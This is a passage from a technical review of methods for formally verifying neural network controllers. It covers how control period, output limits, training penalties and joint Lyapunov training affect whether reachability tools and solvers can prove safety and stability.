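The evidence on certificates is harder to interpret. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) compared barrier functions, which are certificates that prove a system stays out of unsafe states. The networks had two layers of 32 neurons and different activation functions. On a spacecraft task, the ReLU certificate passed verification within four hours, while the tanh certificate contained a violation. But the paper checked ReLU certificates with a dedicated exact verifier and the others with general-purpose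 solvers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the activation function from that of the verification method.

### The same controller as a decision tree

A network's form can affect a proof even when its behaviour stays the same. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023), each network scores a short list of actions, such as pushing left or right, and the controller takes the action with the highest score.

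Their algorithm converts such a ReLU network into a decision tree that always chooses the same action as the network. Each branching point tests whether a linear function of the state is positive, and each leaf contains an action. The algorithm works through the neurons in order and uses linear programming to check whether both outcomes are possible for states that can reach that point. It adds a branch only if they are.

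For example, a network could have one hidden neuron, max(0, x₁), and three actions that score 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output. It chooses the first action when x₁ is at most 0.001 and the third otherwise. A formula for the network needs an extra variable for the hidden neuron and inequalities that define it. The decision tree needs neither, because it tests x₁ directly.

The number of branches grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs. With two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the main term in the bound on the number of branches is about 260,000 for two inputs and 1.9 billion for four. The trees in the experiments were much smaller, and each conversion took less than a minute.

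Chang and colleagues tested the trees on two Gym tasks, CartPole and MountainCar. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The team trained the networks for 10 million steps but did not name the training algorithm in the main text.

The first method encoded the whole run as one formula, with a copy of the controller for every step. For MountainCar, the controllers tested were a network with a single hidden neuron and its three-leaf tree. The solver took more than 60,000 s (almost 17 hours) on runs longer than 38 steps with the network or 64 steps with the tree. For CartPole, the solver failed to finish within 60,000 s on runs longer than ten steps for any controller, network or tree, while the competition's CartPole problem requires 500 steps.

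They then split the run into short pieces and enclosed the reachable states in a rectangle after each one, which let them handle 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole. The trees were up to 21 times as fast to verify as the networks on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole, and the advantage grew with the number of network layers.

This comparison isolates the effect of the controller's form better than the others isolate the effects of their design choices, because the tree and the network compute the same function and were analysed with the same solver. It also shows that simplifying the network has limits, since even for a network with one hidden neuron, the solver ran out of time after 38 steps. The repeated interaction between controller and plant was enough to make the problem hard.

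### Control period

More decisions per second usually improve control but make a proof harder. At every decision, a tool has to enclose the network's output again, and it usually simplifies the resulting set of states. Halving the control period doubles how often this happens. An error in the torque has less effect when it acts for half as long, but the error from simplifying the set may not shrink at all.

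ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured the effect of the control rate on an aircraft that uses camera images to stay on a taxiway. They divided its position and heading into 128 × 128 cells and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. When they changed only the control rate, the method found 90, 89, 76 and 0 per cent of the cells to be safe at 1, 2, 10 and 100 decisions per second.

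The cells explain the collapse. Each is about 0.17 m wide, and the aircraft taxies at 5 m/s. At a heading error of 10 degrees, it drifts sideways by 0.87 m in a second, or about five cells. At 100 Hz, it drifts by less than 0.01 m per step, so it takes about 20 steps to cross a cell. But if any state in a cell crosses the edge, the tool has to include the entire neighbouring cell and start the next step from all of it. The computed set can therefore spread by a whole cell at every step.

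ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also analysed a controller that acts continuously, replacing the network in each region with a linear formula plus an error band. This raised the safe share to 84 per cent. None of these percentages is completely proven, because the fixed-rate analyses use the same error bands, and two leading network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute the bands for about 80 per cent of the cells. The verifiers refuted the bands for a few cells. Widening the bands by a tenth reduced the continuous controller's safe share to 83 per cent and left most of the open checks unresolved.

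*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) appears to show that faster control is easier to verify. Cai, Fan and Bak studied a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. They divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells and ran the controller at 5, 10 and 20 Hz. Their proofs succeeded for 2,669 cells at 5 Hz and 6,035 at 20 Hz, according to a table in the appendix. The proofs apply only to camera images generated by a second neural network, not to those from a real camera.

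The labels for 5 and 20 Hz in that table are almost certainly swapped. The row labelled 5 Hz has 3,463 cells that simulations found unsafe and 2,669 that the tool proved safe, which leaves 3,868 undecided. The main text gives the same number for the original controller, which acts every 0.05 s (20 Hz). It also describes lower rates as easier to verify. The table below uses the corrected labels. Its middle columns give the number of cells the tool proved safe when it followed one, two or three control steps before rounding the result to whole cells.

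| Control rate | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Unsafe in simulation | Undecided after three-step analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| 10 Hz | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |

The two studies therefore agree. Lowering the control frequency from 20 to 5 Hz cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7 to 3.5 per cent, while the number of cells found unsafe in simulation rose by only 4.4 per cent.

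The number of decisions also seems to matter less here than how often the tool rounds. With 0.1 s between roundings, the tool proves 384 cells using two steps at 20 Hz and 390 using one step at 10 Hz. With 0.2 s, it proves 2,892 using two steps at 10 Hz and 2,859 using one step at 5 Hz. A designer who needs fast control can therefore recover much of the lost precision by combining steps, but this takes more computing time. For the 10 Hz car, going from one step to three raised the computing time from 125 to 374 GPU-hours. On the taxiing aircraft, where Cai and colleagues used an exact network analysis, two steps took 3,955 hours instead of 51 and reduced the final set from 383 cells to 240.

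Both studies round to a fixed grid, and the resulting error is especially harmful when the control period is short. Taylor models and zonotopes avoid this error, but they still enclose the network's output at every decision.

Lengthening the control period can also make the system unstable. In the earlier example, a torque of −4θ̇ multiplied the pendulum's angular velocity by −0.6 at each decision, so the motion died out. If the period doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 s, the factor becomes 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.2, and the pendulum's speed more than doubles at each step. A designer who wants a longer period should therefore also train with it, so that PPO can learn a gentler response.

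### Output limits

Any torque limit helps a proof if the tool takes it into account. In the competition's pendulum, a motor limited to ±2 can change the angular velocity by at most 0.8 rad/s per control period, however loose the bounds on the network are.

A hard clip cuts the output off at the limit, while a squashing function such as tanh bends it smoothly towards the limit. The clip is the natural choice for exact methods because two ReLU neurons reproduce it, so Schwan and colleagues can include it in a mixed-integer program without approximation. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) also adds the clip as two extra ReLU layers, and loses no precision because hybrid zonotopes can represent both sides of each kink. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) analyses the clip directly,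 as an activation function called hard tanh.

Tools based on linear relaxation do lose precision, as *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) points out, because they have to relax the two extra ReLUs as well. For limits of ±2, its construction turns an output y into

2 − max(0, 4 − max(0, y + 2))

Suppose y lies between 1 and 5, so the true torque lies between 1 and 2. The inner ReLU is always on, which leaves 2 − max(0, 2 − y). If the tool replaces the remaining ReLU with the lower line 2 − y, the upper bound on the torque is y, which allows a torque of 5. If it uses the flat line 0, the upper bound is 2, the motor's real limit. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* therefore recommends the flat line for both extra ReLUs. However, the upper bound then no longer depends on the state, so it does not reflect that a smaller y gives a smaller torque.

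A comparable squashing function is 2 tanh(y/2), which has the same limits and slope at zero. The table gives the smallest gap, in units of torque, between two parallel lines that enclose each function.

| Range of y | Hard clip | Tanh squashing |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 0.04 |

The clip is exact when every state in the set falls on the same side of the limit. If the set straddles the limit, the enclosure is about three times as loose as for tanh, and its upper line reaches 2.5, above what the motor can deliver. Tanh always adds some error, but at this slope the error is small. Tanh is therefore better for a controller whose output keeps crossing the limit, and the clip is better for one whose output stays well within it. Splitting the set where y = 2 can remove the clip's error entirely, whereas splitting only reduces the error from tanh.

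The running times in *POLAR* suggest that a smooth output slows verification only slightly. On all six benchmarks, the mixed networks, which presumably use tanh or sigmoid only in the output layer, took at most one second longer than the pure ReLU networks. The competition's docking network also uses tanh to limit its output, but nobody has published a matching network with a hard clip, so we can't tell from the failed proofs which is easier to verify.

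A designer cannot simply swap one limit for the other after training. At y = 2, the clip gives the full torque of 2, while the squashed version gives only 1.52. If the squashed version replaced the clip, the proof would be about a weaker controller than the one PPO trained.

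## Which changes to training make a controller easier to verify?

PPO optimises for reward alone, so designers who want an easily verified controller have to change the training. Most methods add a penalty to the objective. Some penalise differences between the actions at sampled states, which helps a verifier only indirectly. Others penalise the bounds a verifier would compute for the network, or the reachable sets of the whole closed loop. Researchers have tested most of these penalties with algorithms other than PPO.

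### Penalties on changes in the action

CAPS, the smoothness penalty that Mysore and colleagues tested on a drone, subtracts two terms from the objective that the algorithm maximises:

J − λ_T ‖π(xₜ) − π(xₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S ‖π(xₜ) − π(x̃ₜ)‖

J is the original objective, and λ_T and λ_S are weights. The first penalty compares the actions at two consecutive states of a run. The second compares the action at xₜ with the action at a nearby state x̃ₜ, drawn from a Gaussian around xₜ.

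The table gives PPO's results on four simulated tasks, averaged over 11 trained agents. The jitter scores are in thousandths, on a different scale from Kwak and Hwang's.

| Task | Jitter, PPO | Jitter, PPO with CAPS | Reward, PPO | Reward, PPO with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9.29 | 8.09 | −669 | −590 |
| LunarLander | 11.4 | 10.0 | 169 | 141 |
| Reacher | 4.49 | 3.38 | −4.37 | −4.69 |
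| Ant | 6.09 | 1.60 | 3,735 | 4,257 |

CAPS removed 74 per cent of the jitter on Ant, a four-legged robot, but only 12 or 13 per cent on the pendulum and LunarLander. The changes in reward are all smaller than the spread between agents. The pendulum row is weak evidence because PPO had hardly learned the task, on which the other three algorithms scored between −140 and −153. The loss of reward is clearer with DDPG on the pendulum, where CAPS cut jitter by 85 per cent but lowered reward from −146 to −188.

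Making a policy smoother does not verify it, because the penalties are averages over sampled pairs of states, and a network can have a low average and still be very steep somewhere. Suppose the torque rises by 2 as the angle goes from 0 to 1 rad, and training compares states whose angles differ by 0.008 rad on average. If the torque rises steadily, the two torques differ by 0.016 on average. If the whole rise happens within a strip 0.001 rad wide, only about 0.8 per cent of the pairs lie on opposite sides of it, but their torques differ by 2, so the average is again 0.016. The penalty is therefore the same, although the Lipschitz constant is 2,000 instead of 2. Squaring the differences would make the penalty for the sudden rise nearly 80 times that for the steady one, but the sudden rise would still show up only in the few pairs that straddle the strip.

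A penalty on the Lipschitz constant itself covers every state. Training can penalise the amount by which the product of the weight matrices' norms, an upper bound on the constant, exceeds a threshold:

λ max(0, ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ − K₀)

Because a lower constant allows a coarser grid check, this penalty is closer to what a verifier needs than CAPS is.

The limit can also rule out controllers that work. On the competition's pendulum, the torque has to grow by at least 0.25 per radian of lean to overcome gravity, which is well within the limit of 3 that Žikelić and colleagues used. Under Earth's gravity, the same pendulum would need at least 2.45 per radian, before allowing for damping. The limit is stricter in practice because the product overestimates the true constant. It is uncertain how much the penalty helps PPO, because Badings and colleagues tested training without it only on other algorithms.

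### Training on sets of states

Set-based reinforcement learning replaces each training state with a set of states and penalises the size of the resulting set of actions. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) built it on DDPG in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

At each step, the method forms the box of all states within ε of the measured state x in every coordinate. It encloses the network's outputs over this box in a zonotope, then applies the action at the zonotope's centre c to the plant. If w is the zonotope's width, the policy network for a single action maximises the average of

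Q(x, c) − (η/ε) ln w

The first term, DDPG's usual objective, is the estimated value of the action, and the second favours narrow sets of actions. Wendl and colleagues set η and ε to 0.1, so halving the width improves the objective by ln 2, or about 0.69. In principle, a network that ignores its input has zero width and an infinitely good score, so η has to be small enough for the reward to matter. In their tests, very large values of η slowed or prevented learning.

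Adversarial training also aims to make the network robust to errors in the measured state, but it searches the box for a single state that leads to a particularly bad action and trains on that state. The search can miss worse states, and a network that is robust to one search method may fail against another. The zonotope contains the actions for every state in the box, so shrinking it limits all of those actions at once.

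Wendl and colleagues compared controllers by using CORA to compute a guaranteed lower bound on each controller's return when every measurement can be wrong by up to a given amount. Adversarially trained controllers did well against the attacks used in their training, but their guaranteed returns were no better than those of ordinary DDPG controllers. Set-based controllers tolerated measurement errors up to nine times as large before verification failed.

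Set-based training reduced performance somewhat when the measurements were accurate. A drone moving vertically, for example, flew more slowly under a set-trained controller and reached its target height later. A second version of the method, which also propagates sets through the network that estimates Q, can recover some of the lost performance. Ten rounds of pendulum training took 1.8 s with ordinary DDPG, 2.9 s with the first version and 7.7 s with the second. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a larger state, the first version took nearly eight times as long as ordinary training.

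### The navigation benchmark

The 2026 competition includes a direct test of set-based training. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin along each axis after 6 seconds, without touching a square obstacle. The controller makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues provide two networks, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by set-based training. Both have two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. They call the second method adversarial training, but describe updates based on entire sets of inputs and cite Wendl and colleagues.

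| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s, 640 pieces | verified, 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | verified, 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained network than on the other network, mainly because it had to split the problem repeatedly for the other network. CROWN-Reach split the problem into only a twenty-fifth as many pieces for the set-trained network, but its running time fell only to a sixth because it analyses many pieces in parallel.

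The training used zonotopes, but it also helped CROWN-Reach, which does not use them, so the gain is not specific to zonotopes. Penalising the zonotope's width also shrinks the true range of actions, which leaves any tool less to enclose. Koller, Ladner and Althoff worked on both the training method and CORA, so the results from other teams' tools are particularly useful.

This comparison isolates the effect of training better than most, because the plant, the requirement and the architecture are the same for both networks. But there is only one network of each kind, so some of the gap could be luck. Wendl and colleagues report similar times for their own navigation controllers, with CORA taking 2.0 s on the set-trained controller and 423 s on the other. In their test, NNV also verified only the set-trained controller, and took 32 minutes. None of this is direct evidence about PPO, since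 their method builds on DDPG and the algorithm used to train the competition's networks is not stated.

### An interval penalty in PPO

Penalising the set of actions does not depend on DDPG. The width of the set is a function of the policy network's weights, so PPO can add it to its own loss. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, did this for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables and six motors. They minimised

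L = L_PPO + λ · average of (u − l)²

L_PPO is PPO's usual loss. Interval bound propagation computes l and u, which are lower and upper bounds on one action over a small box around a training state. The average is over the six actions and the states in each batch of training data.

Both the size of the box and λ rose gradually from zero between 10 and 60 per cent of the way through training. The final box extended 0.05 standard deviations in each direction along every input, and the final λ was 3. At that point the bounds on an action lay about 0.046 either side of their midpoint, on a scale where the motors' limits are ±1, and the penalty added only about 0.025 to the loss.

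In set-based training, penalising the squared width of the bounds instead of its logarithm concentrates the penalty on the states where the bounds are widest. Narrowing an interval from 2 to 1 reduces the squared penalty by 3, while narrowing it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces it by only 0.03. A logarithmic penalty falls by the same amount in both cases. The squared penalty nearly vanishes once the bounds are narrow, so it avoids rewarding the controller for ignoring its input altogether.

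The controller has one hidden layer of 128 neurons with Bernstein polynomials as activation functions. For a neuron whose weighted sum z lies in a fixed range, let t go from 0 to 1 as z crosses that range. The activation of degree n is

σ(z) = c₀B₀(t) + c₁B₁(t) + … + cₙBₙ(t)

Bᵢ(t) = (n choose i) tⁱ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Training can adjust the coefficients c as well as the network's weights. At every t, the functions Bᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so σ(z) is a weighted average of the coefficients. It therefore always lies between the smallest and largest coefficients, which gives a verifier bounds with almost no computation.

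For example, the coefficients 0, 1 and 0 give σ = 2t(1 − t). They bound the output between 0 and 1, although its true maximum is 0.5. On the first half of the range, the same curve has coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which give the exact bounds. Splitting a neuron's range therefore tightens the bounds quickly, and computing the new coefficients takes only a few averages. However, these properties hold only within the chosen range, and a polynomial of degree 9 can grow rapidly outside it. Albool and Shoukry set each range from the values seen in training and added a margin of 10 per cent at each end.

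After a million training steps, the controller earned an average return of 4,339 over ten runs, with a spread of 386. Albool and Shoukry used 19 training runs to choose the learning rate and the final λ, but they trained the controller itself with a single random seed. The experiment shows that PPO can train a controller to run with the penalty in place. They report no matching controller without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much easier the penalty made verification or whether it reduced the reward.

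### Working backwards from a fall

In a further 50 runs of 1,000 steps, with no noise in the controller or the simulator, the robot fell eight times. Albool and Shoukry counted a run as a fall if the robot pitched past 1 rad and did not recover. With only 50 random starts, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 8 and 29 per cent. The penalty limits how much small input errors change the actions, but this does not guarantee that the robot will stay upright.

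They used backward reachability to find out which states lead to five of these falls. Unlike forward reachability, this begins with a target set Y and finds the starting states that end up there:

{x in X : f(x) is in Y}

Here X is the box of starting states, and f gives the state after a chosen number of steps. On the step-by-step pendulum, for instance, the states that lean more than 1 rad to the positive side after one step are those with θ + 0.05θ̇ > 1.

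*BernBRS* encloses the set of states that reach the target between an inner set and an outer set. Every state in the inner set is guaranteed to reach the target, no state outside the outer set can reach it, and the states in between are undecided. The tool divides X into pieces and computes linear bounds on the output for each one. It accepts a piece if the bounds lie entirely inside the target and discards it if they lie entirely outside. Otherwise it splits the input or the neurons that contribute most to the gap between the bounds.

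The designer gets a map of good and bad starting states instead of a single answer for the whole set. In this experiment, the target was a pitch of at least 1 rad at a moment just after the fall. Albool and Shoukry took boxes around the recorded state at each of the 20 steps before that moment, the earliest being one second before it. With two box sizes for each of the five falls, this gave 200 problems, which took 12.4 hours on graphics processors, or just under four minutes each. A state outside the outer set avoids that pitch at that moment, but could still lead to a fall earlier or later.

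These certificates do not hold for the simulator. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind HalfCheetah, computes contact forces whenever the robot's feet touch the ground, and Albool and Shoukry's method requires a plant whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action. They obtained one by nudging each state variable and action slightly at every step of a simulated path and recording how the next state changed:

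xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜ clip(π(xₜ), −1, 1) + cₜ

They then merged this formula with the controller, which turned 20 steps of the closed loop into a single network with 40 layers and 3,360 neurons. The certificates are exact for that network, but the matrices describe how the robot responds close to one path. If a foot lands a step earlier than it did on that path, the matrices do not capture the abrupt change in the real forces. In some cases the model's state variables reached values of about a million, which is impossible for a running robot. The path used for one of the five linearisations also differed from the recorded fall by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller box.

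Albool and Shoukry state these limits and use MuJoCo to replay states certified under the model to lead to a fall. The replays can reveal errors in the model, but they test only sampled states.

### Reachable sets inside the training loop

The penalties described so far apply only to the network, but a verifier's errors build up as the network and the plant interact. The most direct approach is to compute the closed loop's reachable sets during training and penalise those. This is possible because CROWN's bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds.

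Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train controllers this way without any reward. In each iteration, CROWN computes a box of possible states for every step up to a fixed horizon. The loss adds up several terms with different weights. One is the distance from the centre of each box to the goal, another measures overlap with obstacles, and a third favours overlap with the goal region. The term aimed most directly at the verifier is the total volume of the boxes:

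L_vol = Σₜ Πᵢ (upper boundₜ,ᵢ − lower boundₜ,ᵢ)

The product over i multiplies the side lengths of the box at step t.

One experiment compared two controllers for a simple vehicle, trained with weights of 4 and 0.05 on the volume penalty. Their simulated runs were almost identical, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the controller trained with the larger weight. The looseness of the bounds therefore depends on more than how the controller behaves, and training can remove some of it while barely changing that behaviour. Without the stronger penalty, getting equally tight bounds would require a slower method with more splitting.

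Verification succeeded for a vehicle that reaches its goal past two obstacles in 24 steps and a drone with six state variables that does so in 20. Another training term encouraged the boxes to stop moving late in the run. In that experiment, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, so no state in the earlier box can ever leave it. This extends a proof about finitely many steps to all future time, though the box was 5.5 units long and the goal region only 1. On a smaller example, an oscillating system with two state variables, training took 45 s, compared with 188 s for an earlier method that estimated the gradients numerically.

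Tight boxes are not always free. On the linearised pendulum, the torque −(θ + 0.5ω) made step-by-step boxes grow by 5.8 per cent per step, and they crossed a lean of 0.5 rad at the 29th step. The torque −(0.5θ + 1.25ω) pushes half as hard against the lean and damps the motion more strongly. The closed loop becomes

θ becomes θ + 0.05ω

ω becomes −0.1θ + 0.5ω

The boxes now grow by only 1 per cent per step, so the same crude tool can prove that the lean stays within 0.5 rad for 157 steps, or almost 8 seconds. But the real pendulum also returns to upright more slowly. Its lean takes 3.4 s to halve, compared with about 0.34 s for the swings under the first controller. A loss that weights volume too heavily could push training towards a sluggish controller like this.

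### Adding the reachable sets to a reward

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, keep the reward and add a penalty for reachable sets that touch an unsafe region:

L = L_SafeRL + λ L_Bound

L_SafeRL is the loss of an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm, which discourages violations in simulated runs. For an obstacle between a and b and a computed position between l and u, the penalty in L_Bound is

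max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

For example, if the obstacle lies between 2 and 3 and the computed position lies between 1 and 2.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The penalty is zero when the two intervals do not overlap.

At the start of training, bounds over 50 steps are far too loose to be useful. Wu and colleagues therefore begin with a horizon of one step and extend it gradually. They also store the groups of starting states that came closest to an unsafe region at earlier steps and keep training on them, so that progress at step 30 does not undo the proof for step 10. To save memory and time, they compute long horizons in stages, starting each stage from the box that ended the previous one. If some starting states still fail verification, they train additional controllers for those states, and the system selects a controller based on its starting state.

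Their five tasks involve cars and drones, and they compared the method with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms, three based on PPO. The table shows one of these, PPO-Lag, which penalises safety violations and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. "Steps verified" is the longest horizon over which every starting state passed. The two percentages are the shares of starting states from which PPO-Lag was safe over the new method's horizon, first in simulation and then according to the verifier.

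| Task | Steps verified, new method | Steps verified, PPO-Lag | PPO-Lag, safe in simulation | PPO-Lag, verified | Reward, new method | Reward, PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 7 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 214 | 326 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 50 | 6 | 87.8% | 72.8% | 401 | 303 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 5 | 83.4% | 0% | 401 | 405 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 3 | 99.6% | 0% | 364 | 371 |
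| 3D drone | 15 | 3 | 85.2% | 0% | 122 | 132 |

The best of the five competing algorithms verified 14 steps, on the 2D drone with fixed obstacles. The new method's controllers also had no violations in simulated runs of 500 steps.

The short horizons for PPO-Lag have different causes. With the car and moving obstacles, it violated the safety limits from about 12 per cent of the starting states, so no verifier could have proved it safe. The 2D drone with moving obstacles is better evidence about verifiability, because PPO-Lag was safe from 99.6 per cent of the starting states in simulation, yet the verifier could not confirm any of them over 50 steps. The new method made all of them verifiable and lowered the reward by only 2 per cent.

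The trade-off was much worse in lane following. PPO-Lag's horizon was only 7 steps, compared with 80, because the horizon counts only the steps for which every starting state passes. However, 98.6 per cent of its starting states passed for the full 80 steps. Raising this to 100 per cent came with a reward about a third lower. The reward was also 44 per cent lower than that of the best competing algorithm, which had a reward of 383 with 99.8 per cent of starting states verified.

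The new method needed one controller for lane following, two for the car with moving obstacles, four for the 2D drone with fixed obstacles and two for the 2D drone with moving obstacles. Part of its advantage on the last three tasks may come from using several controllers rather than from the penalty. The proofs treat the plant as a ReLU network that approximates the vehicle's motion one step at a time. This lets α,β-CROWN analyse the whole closed loop as a single network, but the proofs don't cover any difference between the plant network and the real equations of motion.

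## Is it better to build the controller and its proof together?

If the plant is small and its equations are known, it is often easier to prove stability by training the controller and its Lyapunov function together than by certifying a finished PPO network. The method needs a good model, and most of its proofs are for systems with two to six state variables. Designers who want to keep the PPO network can instead extract a simpler program from it and verify that, or let a verified backup controller take over when necessary.

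### The counterexample loop with a trainable controller

When the controller is fixed, the search for a Lyapunov function V alternates between training V and looking for counterexamples, which are states where V does not decrease. Joint training runs the same loop but also adjusts the controller, usually starting from one that roughly works. It can therefore repair a violation by changing either V or the controller. For example, if V rises at some state because the controller applies torque in the wrong direction, training can correct the torque.

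Joint training can also rule out an off-target resting point. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, define the controller as

π(x) = clip(φ(x) − φ(x\*) + u\*, lower limit, upper limit)

where φ is the network, x\* the target and u\* the action that holds the plant there. At the target the two network terms cancel, which leaves exactly u\*. A designer could build the same correction into a PPO network.

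Not every joint method has ensured that its controller outputs the correct action at the target. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the published controllers of an earlier method and found one that outputs 0.3733 at a target where the correct action is zero. With that output the system cannot stay at the target, so the claim that it converges there was false. A check that skips a small area around the target can miss this error.

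The starting controller is usually a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that engineers compute from the plant's equations. They approximate the equations near the target by linear ones, then find the linear controller with the lowest total cost, where each step's cost is quadratic in the state and the action. For the earlier system x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², this gives u = −1.62x, so each step multiplies the state by 0.38.

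### From two state variables to six

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) helped establish the loop. It represented V with a neural network but kept the controller linear. It used the SMT solver dReal both to find counterexamples and to produce the final proof.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) made the controller a neural network too. They replaced most of the solver calls with a gradient search that starts from random states and moves each one to increase the violation. Mixed-integer programming then provides the proof. Because the plant is nonlinear, their tool divides the states into cells and encloses the plant's motion in each cell between linear bounds. It splits a cell further only when the solver returns a counterexample that does not hold for the real plant.

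On a pendulum with a torque limit of 6, the 2019 method took 519 s on average and succeeded in 20 per cent of runs, while the newer method took 8 s and always succeeded. The average certified areas were 13 and 61, but these averages count failed runs as zero. The 2019 method's successful runs must therefore have averaged about 65, so the newer method was faster and more reliable but did not certify a larger region than a successful run of the older one. A plain LQR controller had a certified area of 14 after less than a second of computation.

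In a rare comparison of starting points, Wu and colleagues began one set of path-tracking runs from LQR and another from reinforcement learning, for which they suggest PPO. The task is to make a vehicle follow a circular path. The certified area averaged 8 from LQR and 9 from reinforcement learning, a difference well within the spread between runs. The search took 10 s from LQR and 14 s from reinforcement learning, which also needed about 155 s of training beforehand. On this task, starting from reinforcement learning gained little over starting from a simple linear controller.

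Larger systems were much harder. For a cart and pole with four state variables, Wu and colleagues needed up to 1.6 hours, and the certified region had a volume of 0.021 inside a box of volume 16. They also reported success on PVTOL, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables, but Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code. The solver worked correctly, but the code made it skip every state where any one of the six variables was within 0.1 of zero, which is 47 per cent of the box. It should have skipped only states where all six were, about a millionth of the box. After the correction, training on PVTOL no longer succeeded.

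Yang and colleagues then changed the condition that V must satisfy. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box, then certified the largest level set that fits inside. The new condition lets the level set extend beyond the box and requires V to fall only where the two overlap, provided that the next state from there is always in the box. Suppose that every state variable shrinks by 10 per cent per step and V is the sum of their squares. The old method certifies the largest ball inside the box, which fills 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions but only 8 per cent in six, while the new one certifies the whole box.

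The new condition made a six-dimensional proof possible for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The gradient search kept finding counterexamples to the old condition, but training succeeded with the new one, and the verifier α,β-CROWN completed the proof in 1.1 hours. Yang and colleagues used only the gradient search during training and ran the verifier afterwards. They also certified a quadrotor that measures distances with a lidar instead of reading its full state. That proof took 8.9 hours and covered eight variables, including the errors in the estimated state. The networks were tiny, with two layers of eight neurons in each quadrotor controller.

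### Larger regions and weaker checks

Li and colleagues aim for the whole region of attraction by training V to resemble a particular function:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt)

Here a and p are positive constants, and the integral runs over all future time, starting from x. W resembles an undiscounted total cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is below 1 if the system converges quickly enough for the integral to be finite, and equals 1 if the system never converges. The edge of the region of attraction is therefore where W reaches 1, a result that goes back to Vladimir Zubov.

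For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1 and runs away from any start beyond them. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral equals −½ ln(1 − x²), which gives

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²)

W is 0.14 at x = 0.5 and 0.68 at x = 0.9, and it reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1.

Simulating every run until it converges would take too long, so the method simulates a short stretch and uses the network's own estimate for the rest, much as PPO's value network estimates the rewards after a batch ends. It draws some training states from inside the current estimate of the region and others from where W is close to 1. It also enlarges the training box to include every state that successful runs pass through. A second stage applies the counterexample loop. The method does not need to start from an LQR controller.

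The table compares the three neural-controller methods, using figures that Li and colleagues collected. Each entry gives the average size of the region and the share of successful runs.

| System | State variables | 2023 method | 2024 method | 2025 method | How the 2025 result was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 61, 100% | 71, 100% | 2,947, 100% | proof, 4 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 9, 100% | 24, 100% | 122, 100% | proof, 4 s |
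| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.021, 100% | not tested | 306, 100% | proof, 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | not tested | 2.3, 100% | 6.6 million, 100% | gradient search |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | not tested | not tested | 1.2 billion, 100% | sampled runs |

The last column matters more than the sizes. The 2024 region for the six-dimensional quadrotor is small but proved. The 2025 region is much larger, but the only evidence for it is a search that found no counterexamples. For that system, Li and colleagues proved only that the state can never leave one level set. The proof took 58 hours and does not show that the state converges. For the full quadrotor, over a million sampled runs converged, but longer gradient searches often found states where V rises.

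Another of their experiments shows how much a sampled check can miss. When they stopped after the first stage, the cart-and-pole controllers always passed the test on sampled runs, but none passed the gradient search or the formal check. The controllers may well have been stable, but V was not yet a valid certificate for them.

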